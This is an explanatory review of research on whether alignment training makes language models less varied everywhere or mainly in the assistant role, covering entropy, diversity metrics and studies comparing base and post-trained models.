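# Does alignment training make language models less varied everywhere, or mainly in the assistant role?

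## What is measured, and what the two views claim

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the sequence and repeating. Developers first train the model to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. This later training makes the model more useful. Hardly anyone disputes that it also makes the model's answers more predictable and more like one another, but researchers disagree about how far the change extends. One view is that the model has become less varied in general. The other is that it has become less varied mainly when it writes as the assistant, and that it remains much closer to how it was before this training when it is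 given a web page or fills in the user's side of a conversation.

### Training stages and roles

The model that exists before any assistant training is the base model. Post-training, or alignment training, covers everything that comes after, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers and train the model to make those answers probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained their models to maximise

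$$R(x,y) = RM(x,y) - \beta\, KL\big(\pi_{RL}(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{SFT}(y|x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $RM$ the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model, and the penalty (they set $\beta$ to 0.05) keeps it from straying too far.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but fits the model directly to the pairs of answers, without a reward model (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*). Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Olmo 3, a family of open models, goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Its developers publish the model after each stage, which is why people on both sides of the question have used it.

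A conversation with an assistant model is a single sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers. The chat template turns a list of messages into that sequence, adding control tokens that mark where each message starts and ends and which role it belongs to: system (directions on how the model should act), user or assistant. To get a reply, the program adds the marker that opens an assistant message. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Researchers can therefore have a post-trained model write either side of the conversation, or drop the template and give the model plain text.

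The assistant role is the turn that post-training teaches the model to write. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that developers typically train only on the assistant's outputs. The same weights produce every other kind of text, so this training could change everything the model writes, or only what follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The assistant role is separate from the character the model plays in it. If a system prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, the pirate's lines still appear in the assistant's turn. The default Assistant persona is the character the model plays when no system prompt assigns another.

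### Entropy, surprise and branching factor

Suppose a model has taken in some text and gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary the probability $p_v$ of coming next. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. Four equally likely tokens give log 4, about 1.39 nats. If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is only about 0.17 nats, although the same four tokens remain possible.

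The surprise of a single token is minus the log of the probability the model gave it. In the lopsided case, the most likely token has a surprise of 0.03 nats and each of the other three has 4.6. The average of these, weighted by probability, is 0.17 nats, which is the entropy again. Entropy is therefore the average surprise when the next token is drawn from the model's own distribution. When the token comes from somewhere else, the surprise can be well above the entropy or below it.

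In *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, Yang and Holtzman (2025) convert nats into a count that is easier to picture. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or the number of sides on a fair die that would be equally hard to predict. Four equally likely tokens have a branching factor of 4, while the lopsided four have a branching factor of about 1.2. Over twenty tokens at these rates, the even distribution leaves about a trillion effective continuations ($4^{20}$) and the lopsided one about 29.

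Yang and Holtzman compute entropy using only the most probable tokens that together reach 90 percent probability, which makes their figures (roughly 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its aligned version) hard to compare with other people's. In the lopsided example, this cutoff leaves one token, so the branching factor is exactly 1. G. and Lindsey define entropy over the whole vocabulary.

### Diversity among whole answers

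Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, while sample diversity measures how much several complete answers to one prompt differ in wording or meaning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* treats the two as distinct kinds of diversity and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently, so a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

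The simplest measure of sample diversity counts n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive tokens, and divides the number of distinct ones by the total. Longer answers repeat more n-grams by chance, and Kirk and colleagues therefore use a corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, write it as

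$$EAD_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

where $T$ is the number of n-grams in the answers, $U$ the number of distinct ones and $V$ the vocabulary size. The denominator is the number of distinct items that $T$ random draws from $V$ would give on average.

N-grams catch wording only. To compare meanings, researchers run each answer through an embedding model, which maps texts of similar meaning to nearby vectors, and take the mean pairwise distance: one minus the average cosine similarity. A value near 0 means that the answers all amount to the same thing. The two measures can move in opposite directions. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues saw the EAD of one Olmo 3 line rise from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The wording had become more varied and the stories more alike. (Both teams also use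 a classifier to judge how often answers contradict or entail one another, as a measure of logical diversity.)

Mean distance becomes less sensitive as variety increases, a weakness that Friedman and Dieng (2022) set out to fix in *The Vendi Score*. If sixteen answers fall into two equal groups, identical within each group and completely different across groups, their mean distance is 0.53. With four groups it is 0.80, and with eight it is 0.93, so the second doubling raises it by only about half as much as the first.

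The Vendi score starts from the matrix of similarities between every pair of answers, divides it by the number of answers, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

For the same three cases, the count is 2, 4 and 8. It ranges from 1, when all the answers are identical, to 16, when no two have anything in common, so it can be interpreted as an effective number of different answers. It is calculated like the branching factor, but over answers instead of tokens. Ecologists use the same exponential to count the effective number of species in a population. The count depends on the similarity function, though. A function that compares only topic will score two opposed essays on the same topic as near duplicates.

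Sampling settings also affect measured diversity. Kirk and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues both drew sixteen answers per prompt, but the first team used a temperature of 1 and the second used 0.6. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, which makes any model's output less varied, whether or not it has had alignment training. The two teams' absolute scores are therefore hard to compare.

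Kirk and colleagues also separate diversity among answers to one prompt from diversity across prompts. For per-input diversity, they score the sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts and average the scores. For cross-input diversity, they take one answer from each prompt and score those answers together. A model that always gave the same answer to a given question, but answered each question differently, would have no per-input diversity but high cross-input diversity. A model that uses the same style and the same few ideas on every subject loses cross-input diversity too.

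### Generating and reading

A model's entropy depends on the text that came before, so it matters where that text came from. Text is on-policy if the model itself generated it in that context, and off-policy if it came from elsewhere, such as a web page, a person, or another model.

A researcher can measure a model's entropy at every token while the model generates freely, or while it is fed a fixed text that supplies each next token regardless of what the model would have chosen (teacher forcing). When a base model and its post-trained version each generate freely, their texts soon diverge, so the gap between their entropies reflects both the change in the model and the difference in the preceding text. Giving both models the same passage removes the difference in text, but the passage is off-policy (not generated by the model being measured) for at least one of them, and the measurement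 may be a poor guide to how that model behaves when it generates freely.

G. and Lindsey measured the token entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, and found a median of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text with no template. The two conditions differ in author, subject matter and format, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Both figures also come from the post-trained model, so finding out how much entropy post-training removed on web text would require the base model's figure on the same pages. Their recorded conversations have a similar complication. A small Qwen model wrote the user's messages, so comparing the assistant's turns with the user's turns also means comparing the model's own text with another model's.

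### Two claims that could be false

In a context $c$, a base model has average entropy $H_{base}(c)$ and its post-trained version has average entropy $H_{post}(c)$. The drop in entropy is $\Delta(c) = H_{base}(c) - H_{post}(c)$.

The global-loss view holds that $\Delta(c)$ is positive and of broadly similar size in every context. Kirk and colleagues come close to this when they write that RLHF models "tend to produce more similar text regardless of the input", but their inputs were texts to summarise and instructions to follow, and they compared RLHF models with SFT models, so their claim is narrower than the global-loss view. The description of the loss as a global byproduct of alignment training comes from G. and Lindsey, who were characterising earlier work. Even the direction of the effect is open to test. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that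 models can be too diverse as well as too uniform, depending on the model and the dataset, though it compares them with the variety in the target data rather than with the base model.

G. and Lindsey hold the context-dependent view that $\Delta(c)$ is large in the assistant role and on the model's own text and much smaller elsewhere. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) defend the related view that the template's role markers and special tokens themselves constrain what the model writes.

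The clearest test is to compare the post-trained model with its base model on web text, without a chat template. If post-training lowers diversity everywhere, the post-trained model should be clearly more certain than the base model on the same pages, so equal certainty would refute the global-loss view. Finding that diversity drops as much on web text as in the assistant's turn would refute the context-dependent view.

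In the user's turn, the global-loss view again predicts the full drop in entropy, while G. and Lindsey should expect most of the entropy to remain. Yun and colleagues' account makes a less clear prediction here, because the user's turn is also inside the template, among the same kind of special tokens.

Having the model play another persona, such as a pirate, tests whether the loss of variety depends on the default Assistant character. If the loss is general, the pirate should be about as predictable, relative to a base model playing the same pirate, as the default Assistant is. If the loss belongs to the assistant role, the pirate should show it too, because the pirate speaks in that role. Entropy should recover only if the loss is tied to the default character. G. and Lindsey describe the drop as strongest under the default Assistant persona, so their view predicts at least some recovery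 under other personas.

Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse from steerability loss. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt specifies none. Steerability loss means that explicit instructions to take another perspective work less well. Neither implies the other. For example, a model might lean individualist when the prompt specifies no perspective and still argue the collectivist case well on request. Steerability also differs from variety, because a model can play a convincing pirate when asked but play it the same way every time.

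Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and not in the generation format. They use "format" to mean whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, not whether the text is in the assistant's turn. Their conclusion therefore does not contradict the context-dependent view, because a loss that appeared only in the assistant's turn would also be in the weights.

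Intermediate cases are possible, and perhaps likelier than either pure one. For example, a base model might have an entropy of 2.0 nats on web text and 1.5 nats in the assistant's turn, and its post-trained version 1.8 and 0.3. Post-training would then have removed 0.2 nats (10 percent) on web text and 1.2 nats (80 percent) in the assistant's turn. The fall in both contexts would support the global-loss view, but most of it is in the assistant's turn, which would support the context-dependent view. With a model like that, the disagreement is about the size of $\Delta(c)$ in each context.

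## The case for a general loss of diversity

The gwern.net page *Generative AI mode collapse* states the global-loss view most plainly. It argues that RLHF and instruction-tuning remove much of a model's variety, and that the damage "goes beyond the intended 'chatbot' or 'assistant'". One of its examples is models that refuse to write unrhymed poems. The term "mode collapse" comes from an older type of generative network, which sometimes learned to produce only a few kinds of output even when its training data was varied.

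*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) did much to popularise the term "mode collapse" for language models. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the company Conjecture, compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

### What the 2022 post reported

When Janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?", the model kept replying that there is no one answer, in nearly the same words, even at a temperature of 1. It gave most tokens a very high probability, often above 99 percent. The base model's replies to the same question varied far more.

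The stock reply also persisted when Janus changed some words partway through an answer and had the model continue from there. Even after one fairly drastic change (a new sentence about people who naively take shadows for substance), the answer ended with its original last sentence, word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned to nonsense before it became usefully varied. So the effect of the training wasn't equivalent to sampling the base model at a lower temperature.

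One explanation is that OpenAI had trained the model to be tactful about controversial questions, and that the question about bugs superficially resembled one. Janus found this insufficient after trying a greentext, a very different kind of text that tells a story in short lines in the style of the message board 4chan. The narrator was a lawyer acting for LaMDA, a Google language model, and the model's continuations repeatedly had him leave just as the story was getting started. OpenAI's training data is unlikely to have contained many greentexts about language models with lawyers, and even less likely to have contained many that ended this way. Janus concluded that the collapse had spread to text far from anything in the instruction data, which is the post's earliest argument for a general loss of diversity.

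A simpler test was to prompt each model for a random integer between 0 and 100. The davinci model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 42, while text-davinci-002 was strongly biased towards 97. Other wordings changed which number it favoured, but it usually gave one number a probability between 10 and 70 percent. It favoured one number even when the prompt described the roll of a fair die.

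The most extreme case in the post is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. His team had accidentally overtrained a model on a reward for positive sentiment, and every prompt they tried led to text about a wedding party. At least once, the model broke off its story and started a new one about a wedding. Janus suggested that training first creates a separate stock answer for each kind of prompt, and that these merge into one as training continues. If so, the global-loss view would describe where post-training leads when developers push it far enough. But the anecdote is second-hand, the team tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and developers normally stop well short of that point.

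### The correction and the reply

Janus had blamed RLHF, including in the post's original title. Within weeks, Janus (2022), in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. According to a commenter who relayed OpenAI's description, the method was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given full marks. The observations still stood, but the correction suggested that their cause was something other than RLHF, or that RLHF had acted indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI told another commenter that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, so text-davinci-002 could have copied its habits from a model trained with RLHF.

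For the global-loss view, the correction does little harm. If two different kinds of post-training both narrow a model, the narrowing looks more like a general consequence of post-training. The harder challenge came in March 2023 from another post out of Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), which added text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The preference for 97 did not appear in it. Over four random-number prompts, two from Janus and two that imitated a Python session and a command line, the base model showed no consistent tendency to have higher entropy than the other two. (The base model here was code-davinci-002, from which OpenAI had built both of the others. Janus had used davinci, which was probably not the parent of text-davinci-002.)

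The greentext result is also weaker evidence than it first appeared. In six of the first ten continuations from davinci, the base model, someone left. These samples show that the ending was already likely before any post-training. Because they used a low temperature (0.3), they don't show that davinci produces it as often as text-davinci-002 under equal conditions.

The 2023 reply also gave a theoretical reason to expect less collapse from RLHF than from SFT. The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the model near its starting point, which limits how much its entropy can change. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. According to the post, though, this limit may be too loose to matter in practice.

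A later note in the same post qualifies its conclusion, citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which had since come out. According to the note, the report showed that RLHF had made the model less calibrated and lowered the entropy of its probabilities on downstream tasks. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80 percent are correct. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, says more generally that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF may undo this by skewing the distribution towards answers that were already likely.

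The calibration result helps the global-loss view because it doesn't concern style or creativity and suggests that the training distorts the probabilities themselves. But the result still comes from tasks given to the model. Overconfidence is also a different fault from sameness, since a model that knows the capital of France should put nearly all its probability on one answer.

### Diversity among whole answers

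A commenter on the 2023 reply objected that next-token entropy might miss the effect, since a model can word each sentence in many ways and still end every story at a wedding. Kirk and colleagues compared whole answers, and their paper became the usual reference for the claim that RLHF reduces diversity. They trained LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on example summaries and then with RLHF on about 64,000 human comparisons. For instruction following, they used SFT and RLHF versions of the same base model from an existing project, AlpacaFarm.

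The RLHF model's sixteen summaries of a single post were much more alike, in both wording and meaning, than the SFT model's. Across different posts, the RLHF model's summaries were also less varied, but by a much smaller margin. The classifier used to detect contradictions showed no meaningful difference in either comparison. Initial tests on the instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference either. Kirk and colleagues attributed this to longer answers and to metrics designed for short ones. The summarisation results also held for a second family of models, OPT, at several sizes.

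The small drop in diversity across posts is the most relevant of these findings, because we would expect it from a model that writes in the same manner about every subject. Kirk and colleagues tested whether the reward model's preferences alone could explain the drop. They used the reward model to pick the best of sixteen summaries from the SFT model, with no further training, and the chosen summaries were about as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so. The drop therefore seems to come from the reinforcement learning and not merely from the reward model's preferences.

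Kirk and colleagues also tried changing the KL penalty. Increasing it lowered both performance and per-input diversity. If the penalty protects variety, as the 2023 reply supposed, increasing it should have raised diversity by bringing the RLHF model closer to the more varied SFT model. They don't claim to know why it didn't. Even a penalty that worked perfectly could only preserve the variety that remained after SFT.

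### Predicting ordinary documents

Everything so far concerns text that the models generated. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) also tested how well aligned models predict existing text. They measured the perplexity (the exponential of the average surprise per token, so lower is better) of two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, and RLHF versions of each on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and BBC news stories newer than the models.

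Li and colleagues found that RLHF models were consistently worse at predicting text than the base models they came from, even on chat data, which RLHF is supposed to prepare a model for. When they trained both versions of each model further on the same kinds of text, the RLHF versions still did worse. If post-training had only taught the models how to behave in a conversation, they should have predicted a news story about as well as before. This is the strongest evidence in the older literature that the change extends beyond chat.

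In the same study, Li and colleagues drew 100 answers from each model to each of 80 short prompts, such as a request for the main differences between Python and JavaScript. They restricted the base model to a smaller pool of likely tokens than the RLHF model (70 percent of the probability at each step, against 90), so that the two had similar n-gram diversity overall. Even so, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60 percent of the RLHF answers on average, and about a quarter of the answers shared a run of 25, roughly a sentence. The researchers then lined up the answers with a program that biologists use to align genetic sequences. In the RLHF answers, the same long phrases, which they call anchor spans, recurred word for word and in the same order, with more varied text in between. They did not find this pattern in the base model's answers.

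Li and colleagues think that the anchor spans and the poor predictions are connected. A model that has to write a long, coherent answer benefits from being able to predict what it will write later, and fixed phrases help it do this. Predicting arbitrary documents instead requires assigning probability to all the ways a text might continue. They argue that because a model's capacity is limited, getting better at writing long answers must make it somewhat worse at predicting arbitrary documents. This is probably the most ambitious version of the global-loss view, since it implies that better training methods could reduce the loss but never eliminate it. The explanation is still a proposal, because their experiments show that both effects occur in the same models but not that one requires the other.

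### Repetition across models, and randomness

Later work used larger samples and newer models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended queries from logs of real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each query from each of more than 70 models. For the 25 models in the main paper, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to a query was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

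These figures need a baseline. Answers to different queries score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues call this only a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the original answers with a stricter baseline. They used pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceed 0.8. So two answers can score above Jiang and colleagues' threshold without sharing an idea. Some of the effect survives, because Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

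The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to form two clusters, the river and the weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the original answers available to them, from 43 of the models, and found that 90.2 percent used the river and only 3.3 percent used anything to do with weaving. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the correction hardly makes the models look more varied. Nobody has measured how often people would choose the river, which is a very old metaphor.

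Jiang and colleagues did not test base models, which is a more basic gap in their evidence on what post-training does. Their results show that assistants are repetitive and that different companies' assistants repeat similar things, but not how much variety the models had before post-training, so they can't establish that any was lost. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination as possible causes, and leave the comparison with base models to future work.

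In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions, Meta's Instruct model and three from the Tulu project. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the base models chose fairly evenly, while the aligned models strongly favoured 7. The chi-squared statistic, which measures distance from an even spread, was roughly ten times higher for the aligned models, or more. The base models' most common answer was also 7, which suggests that post-training exaggerated an existing bias.

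The aligned models looked more random when asked for ten numbers at once, but their sequences still weren't random. At the larger size, three of the four came closer to an even spread than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. A random sequence of ten such numbers most often contains three repeats, as did the base models' sequences, while every aligned model most often produced none.

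The loss of randomness hurts models in games where predictable players lose. West and Potts had each model play rock paper scissors against a program that used the model's probabilities to counter its most likely move. They scored each model by its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses, so a perfectly random player would score 0. The larger base model scored −15.0 and Llama Instruct −50.1. At hide and seek, where random play would score 71.4, the larger base model scored 51.0 and Llama Instruct −38.0. In a small poetry contest, human judges rated the base models' poems the most original, while the aligned models did better on pleasantness.

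### Where the aligned models were writing

Both views predict a loss of variety in the assistant role, so only evidence from outside that role can favour the global-loss view over the other. Most of the evidence presented here comes from within the role.

| Source | What the aligned model was doing | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Janus | Answering questions, giving numbers, continuing a greentext | A base model, probably not its own |
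| The 2023 reply | Giving numbers in dialogues, a Python session and a command line | Its own base model |
| Kirk and colleagues | Summarising posts, following instructions | An SFT model |
| Li and colleagues, sampling | Answering short prompts | Its own base model |
| Li and colleagues, prediction | Predicting existing documents | Its own base model |
| Jiang and colleagues | Answering chatbot users' queries | Other assistants |
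| West and Potts | Giving numbers, playing games, writing poems on request | Its own base model |

Kirk and colleagues' models had little or no assistant persona, but SFT trained them only on the output that follows an input, and the diversity scores measure text in the same position, which is equivalent to an assistant's turn. West and Potts gave each model the prompt format suited to it. That is the fair way to compare performance on a task, but the aligned models then differed from the base models in both format and training, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

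The early OpenAI models are harder to classify, because people used them by typing plain text, without a chat template. Janus found that some prompts produced varied continuations from text-davinci-002, and that the formats most likely to cause collapse were questions and instructions, which resembled its training. When Janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter, its random numbers were spread more evenly than davinci's, but this worked much less well when the same code was placed inside a chat. Janus's post, which gave the global-loss view its vocabulary, therefore also contains an early hint of the context-dependent view.

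The remaining evidence, the perplexity results, does come from outside the assistant role. They show that RLHF made the models worse at predicting ordinary documents, but a model can predict badly by being either too certain or too uncertain. Suppose a model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.1. Its entropy was about 0.33 nats if it put the other 0.9 on a single wrong token, but 2.3 nats if it spread its probability evenly over ten tokens. The surprisal of the actual token is 2.3 nats in both cases, so we can't tell from higher perplexity on a news story whether the model has become more or less certain.

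Li and colleagues found some evidence against a general loss of diversity. On text they had generated themselves, the RLHF models gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base models' average was well below 0.7, both on their own text and on human-written text. But on human-written text, the RLHF models gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did. Li and colleagues take this to suggest that RLHF models lose diversity only in text they generate themselves.

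However, the threshold for "non-negligible" was a probability of one in a hundred million, so the count is a poor substitute for entropy. Ten thousand extra tokens at that level would have a combined probability of one in ten thousand and add about 0.002 nats of entropy. An RLHF model could have this longer tail on a news story and still have lower next-token entropy than its base model.

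## The case for a collapse concentrated in the assistant role

G. and Lindsey measured entropy directly, mostly in newer models, and described the collapse as "sharply context-dependent". Their view is close to what Li and colleagues had suspected from a rough count of tokens.

G. and Lindsey expect this because of a difference between pretraining and post-training. A base model learns to predict documents that already exist, and its predictions don't affect what comes next in them, so nothing in pretraining rewards it for treating its own words differently from anyone else's. Janus, who wrote the 2022 post on mode collapse, had described such models as simulators, which can write as any character in their training data without being any of them. In post-training, developers usually train the model to produce only the assistant's messages, and often judge each message as a whole. Each token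 the model samples then becomes part of the text it has to continue, and the randomness accumulates. G. and Lindsey reason that a model trained this way would benefit from detecting when it is the one writing, and from being more certain when it is. They call this change a shift from simulation to "enaction".

Li and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the fixed phrases in RLHF answers, but they expected a model that plans its answers well to get worse at predicting text in general. If G. and Lindsey are right, a model can be highly predictable when it writes as the assistant and still spread its probability over many possible next words when it reads a web page.

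### Conversations and web pages

G. and Lindsey began by simulating conversations on 30 open-ended topics. Five post-trained models each played the assistant, while a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote the user's messages. The researchers recorded the assistant model's entropy at every token and averaged it separately over the assistant's and user's messages. For all five models, the average was lower in the assistant's messages.

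The context-dependent view predicts this result, but the comparison is also between the model's own text and Qwen's. The content differs too, since a user's next question can be about almost anything, while much of an explanation follows from the question and the explanation's first sentences. G. and Lindsey don't report a base model's entropy on the same conversations, so some of the gap may have existed before post-training.

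The medians mentioned earlier, 0.02 nats for chat answers and 1.74 nats for web text, come from their second comparison, between Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's chat answers and C4, a large collection of English web pages. With only two possible tokens, an entropy of 0.02 nats means probabilities of about 99.7 and 0.3 percent. An entropy of 1.74 nats is equivalent to an even choice among nearly six tokens. Almost all tokens in the chat answers were below 1 nat, and the two distributions overlapped very little.

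The contrast may look larger than it is because these figures are medians. Many tokens in a chat answer just complete a word or a stock phrase, and they can pull the median close to zero even when a large minority of tokens are uncertain. For example, if 60 percent of the tokens had an entropy of 0.02 nats and the other 40 percent had 0.5, the median would be 0.02 but the mean would be about 0.21, roughly ten times as high.

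According to the paper's abstract, on-policy entropy is 3 to 4 times lower than off-policy entropy "across model families and size classes". This ratio can't come from the medians for chat and web text, which differ by a factor of 87. It appears nowhere else in the paper, and G. and Lindsey don't say which comparison it summarises. The gap between a model's own answers and other models' answers nearly vanishes in the smallest models they tested, so the ratio can't describe that gap at every size. The most likely source is the comparison of assistant turns with user turns, which covers five models and uses means. If so, the ratio combines the effects of role, authorship and content.

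The ratio compares two contexts, not two stages of training, so it doesn't mean that post-training reduced a model's entropy to a third or a quarter of its earlier level.

### The same answers in three formats

G. and Lindsey's next experiment varied role and authorship independently, which the simulated conversations could not do.

Five post-trained models (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-it, DeepSeek-67B-Chat and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat) answered the same 20 questions. G. and Lindsey then fed all the answers to both Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and its base version in three formats: in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, and with no chat template.

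The wording stays the same across the three formats, so comparing one author's answers across them shows the effect of format. Comparing the five authors within one format shows the effect of authorship.

The post-trained Llama had clearly lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, in all three formats. Putting an answer in the assistant's turn lowered entropy further, and the gap between Llama's answers and the others' was largest there. G. and Lindsey conclude that role and authorship contribute independently, and the larger gap in the assistant's turn suggests that they also reinforce each other. By contrast, the base model's entropy was nearly the same whichever model had written the answer, and the format made only a modest difference.

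The base model's results are what make the grid a stronger test than the conversations or the web pages. For any two contexts $c_1$ and $c_2$, the difference between the drops in entropy is

$$\Delta(c_1)-\Delta(c_2) = \big[H_{base}(c_1)-H_{base}(c_2)\big] - \big[H_{post}(c_1)-H_{post}(c_2)\big]$$

Let $c_1$ be Llama's own answers in the assistant's turn, and $c_2$ another model's answers in the same position. The base model's entropy is about the same in both, so the first bracket is close to zero. The post-trained model's entropy is substantially lower in $c_1$, so the second bracket is negative and the whole expression is positive. This means post-training reduced entropy more on Llama's own answers than on the other model's. The same reasoning applies roughly to format, where the first bracket is small but not zero. The global-loss view requires a drop of broadly similar size everywhere,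 which appears to be false for this kind of text.

The calculation doesn't give the size of either drop, though. Suppose the base model had an entropy of 1.0 nat in every cell, while the post-trained model had 0.2 nats on its own answers in the assistant's turn and 0.5 nats on other models' answers without a template. Post-training would then have removed 80 percent of the entropy in the first case and 50 percent in the second. A defender of the global-loss view could fairly call that a general loss with an extra loss on top. G. and Lindsey discuss the gaps within each model, but say little about how far apart the two models are where the gaps are smallest.

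All five models that wrote the grid's answers are post-trained assistants, so even the answers without a template are assistant-style explanations and not ordinary web pages. The post-trained Llama wrote the answers that count as Llama's own, so the base model's flat results can't show whether it would be more certain on text it had written itself. G. and Lindsey did test this with Olmo 3 at different training stages, and the base model showed essentially no advantage on its own output.

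### Predictable authors and familiar text

Two results count against the possibility that Llama's answers are just easier to predict than the other models' answers, perhaps because the wording is blander. First, bland wording should have lowered the base model's entropy too, and it did not. Second, G. and Lindsey had each of the five models read the answers of all five, always in the assistant's turn, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were easier for every model to predict, the other four should also have had their lowest entropy on Llama's.

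G. and Lindsey describe this as models implicitly recognising their own generations. But entropy could fall on familiar text without the model detecting that it wrote the text. A model's own answers consist mostly of tokens it had rated likely, and other experiments in the same paper suggest that unsurprising tokens lead to more certain predictions. This effect alone probably can't explain the difference between post-trained and base models. Li and colleagues had the base version of Llama 2 70B write greedily, always choosing its most likely token, which makes its text as unsurprising as possible at each step. The base model was still less confident on that text than the RLHF version was on its own ordinary samples.

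A model's low entropy on a text is not a reliable sign that the model wrote it. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various short texts. The model gave the answer "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own one-sentence summaries, but near zero for human-written text and for famous passages, such as lines of Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence. Yet its entropy on the famous passages was very low, because it had memorised them. It also claimed the base model's summaries about as confidently as its own. G. suggests this may be because it could have produced them.

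The famous passages also show that a post-trained model can have low entropy on text it didn't write. A text's predictability affects entropy regardless of its author or role, which is another reason to trust the grid more than the comparison of chat answers with web pages.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) provide some independent support for a change in how models respond to their own text. They reported that Llama3-8b-Instruct could reliably distinguish its own outputs from human writing, while the base model could not. However, they tested what the model said about authorship. G. and Lindsey found that at least one kind of explicit report, about whether someone else had supplied the start of an answer, doesn't depend on the internal signals they had linked to entropy.

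### The effect of model size

Models tend to have lower entropy on their own text than on other models' text as they get larger. G. and Lindsey repeated the authorship comparison with two or three post-trained models in each of four size classes (about 2, 8, 30 and 70 billion parameters). In the smallest class, entropy on a model's own answers was about the same as on other models' answers, or slightly higher. In the largest class, it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower. A drop of 0.1 nats reduces the branching factor, or effective number of next tokens, by about 10 percent, and a drop of 0.4 nats reduces it by about a third.

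Qwen is the only family with a model in every class, so differences between families may account for part of the trend. The trend also concerns only the effect of authorship, so small models may still collapse. A model with 2 billion parameters, for example, might have lost a lot of entropy in the assistant's turn, but as much on other models' answers as on its own. The result does suggest that experiments on very small models are a poor way to test whether the loss depends on who wrote the text.

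These figures also suggest that authorship explains only part of the contrast with web text. The medians for chat answers and C4 pages differ by 1.72 nats, while the largest authorship gap in the controlled comparison is about 0.4 nats. Medians and means aren't strictly comparable, and human writing may differ more from Llama's than another assistant's writing does. Even so, much of the contrast probably comes from the format or from web pages being harder to predict.

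### The missing figure for web text

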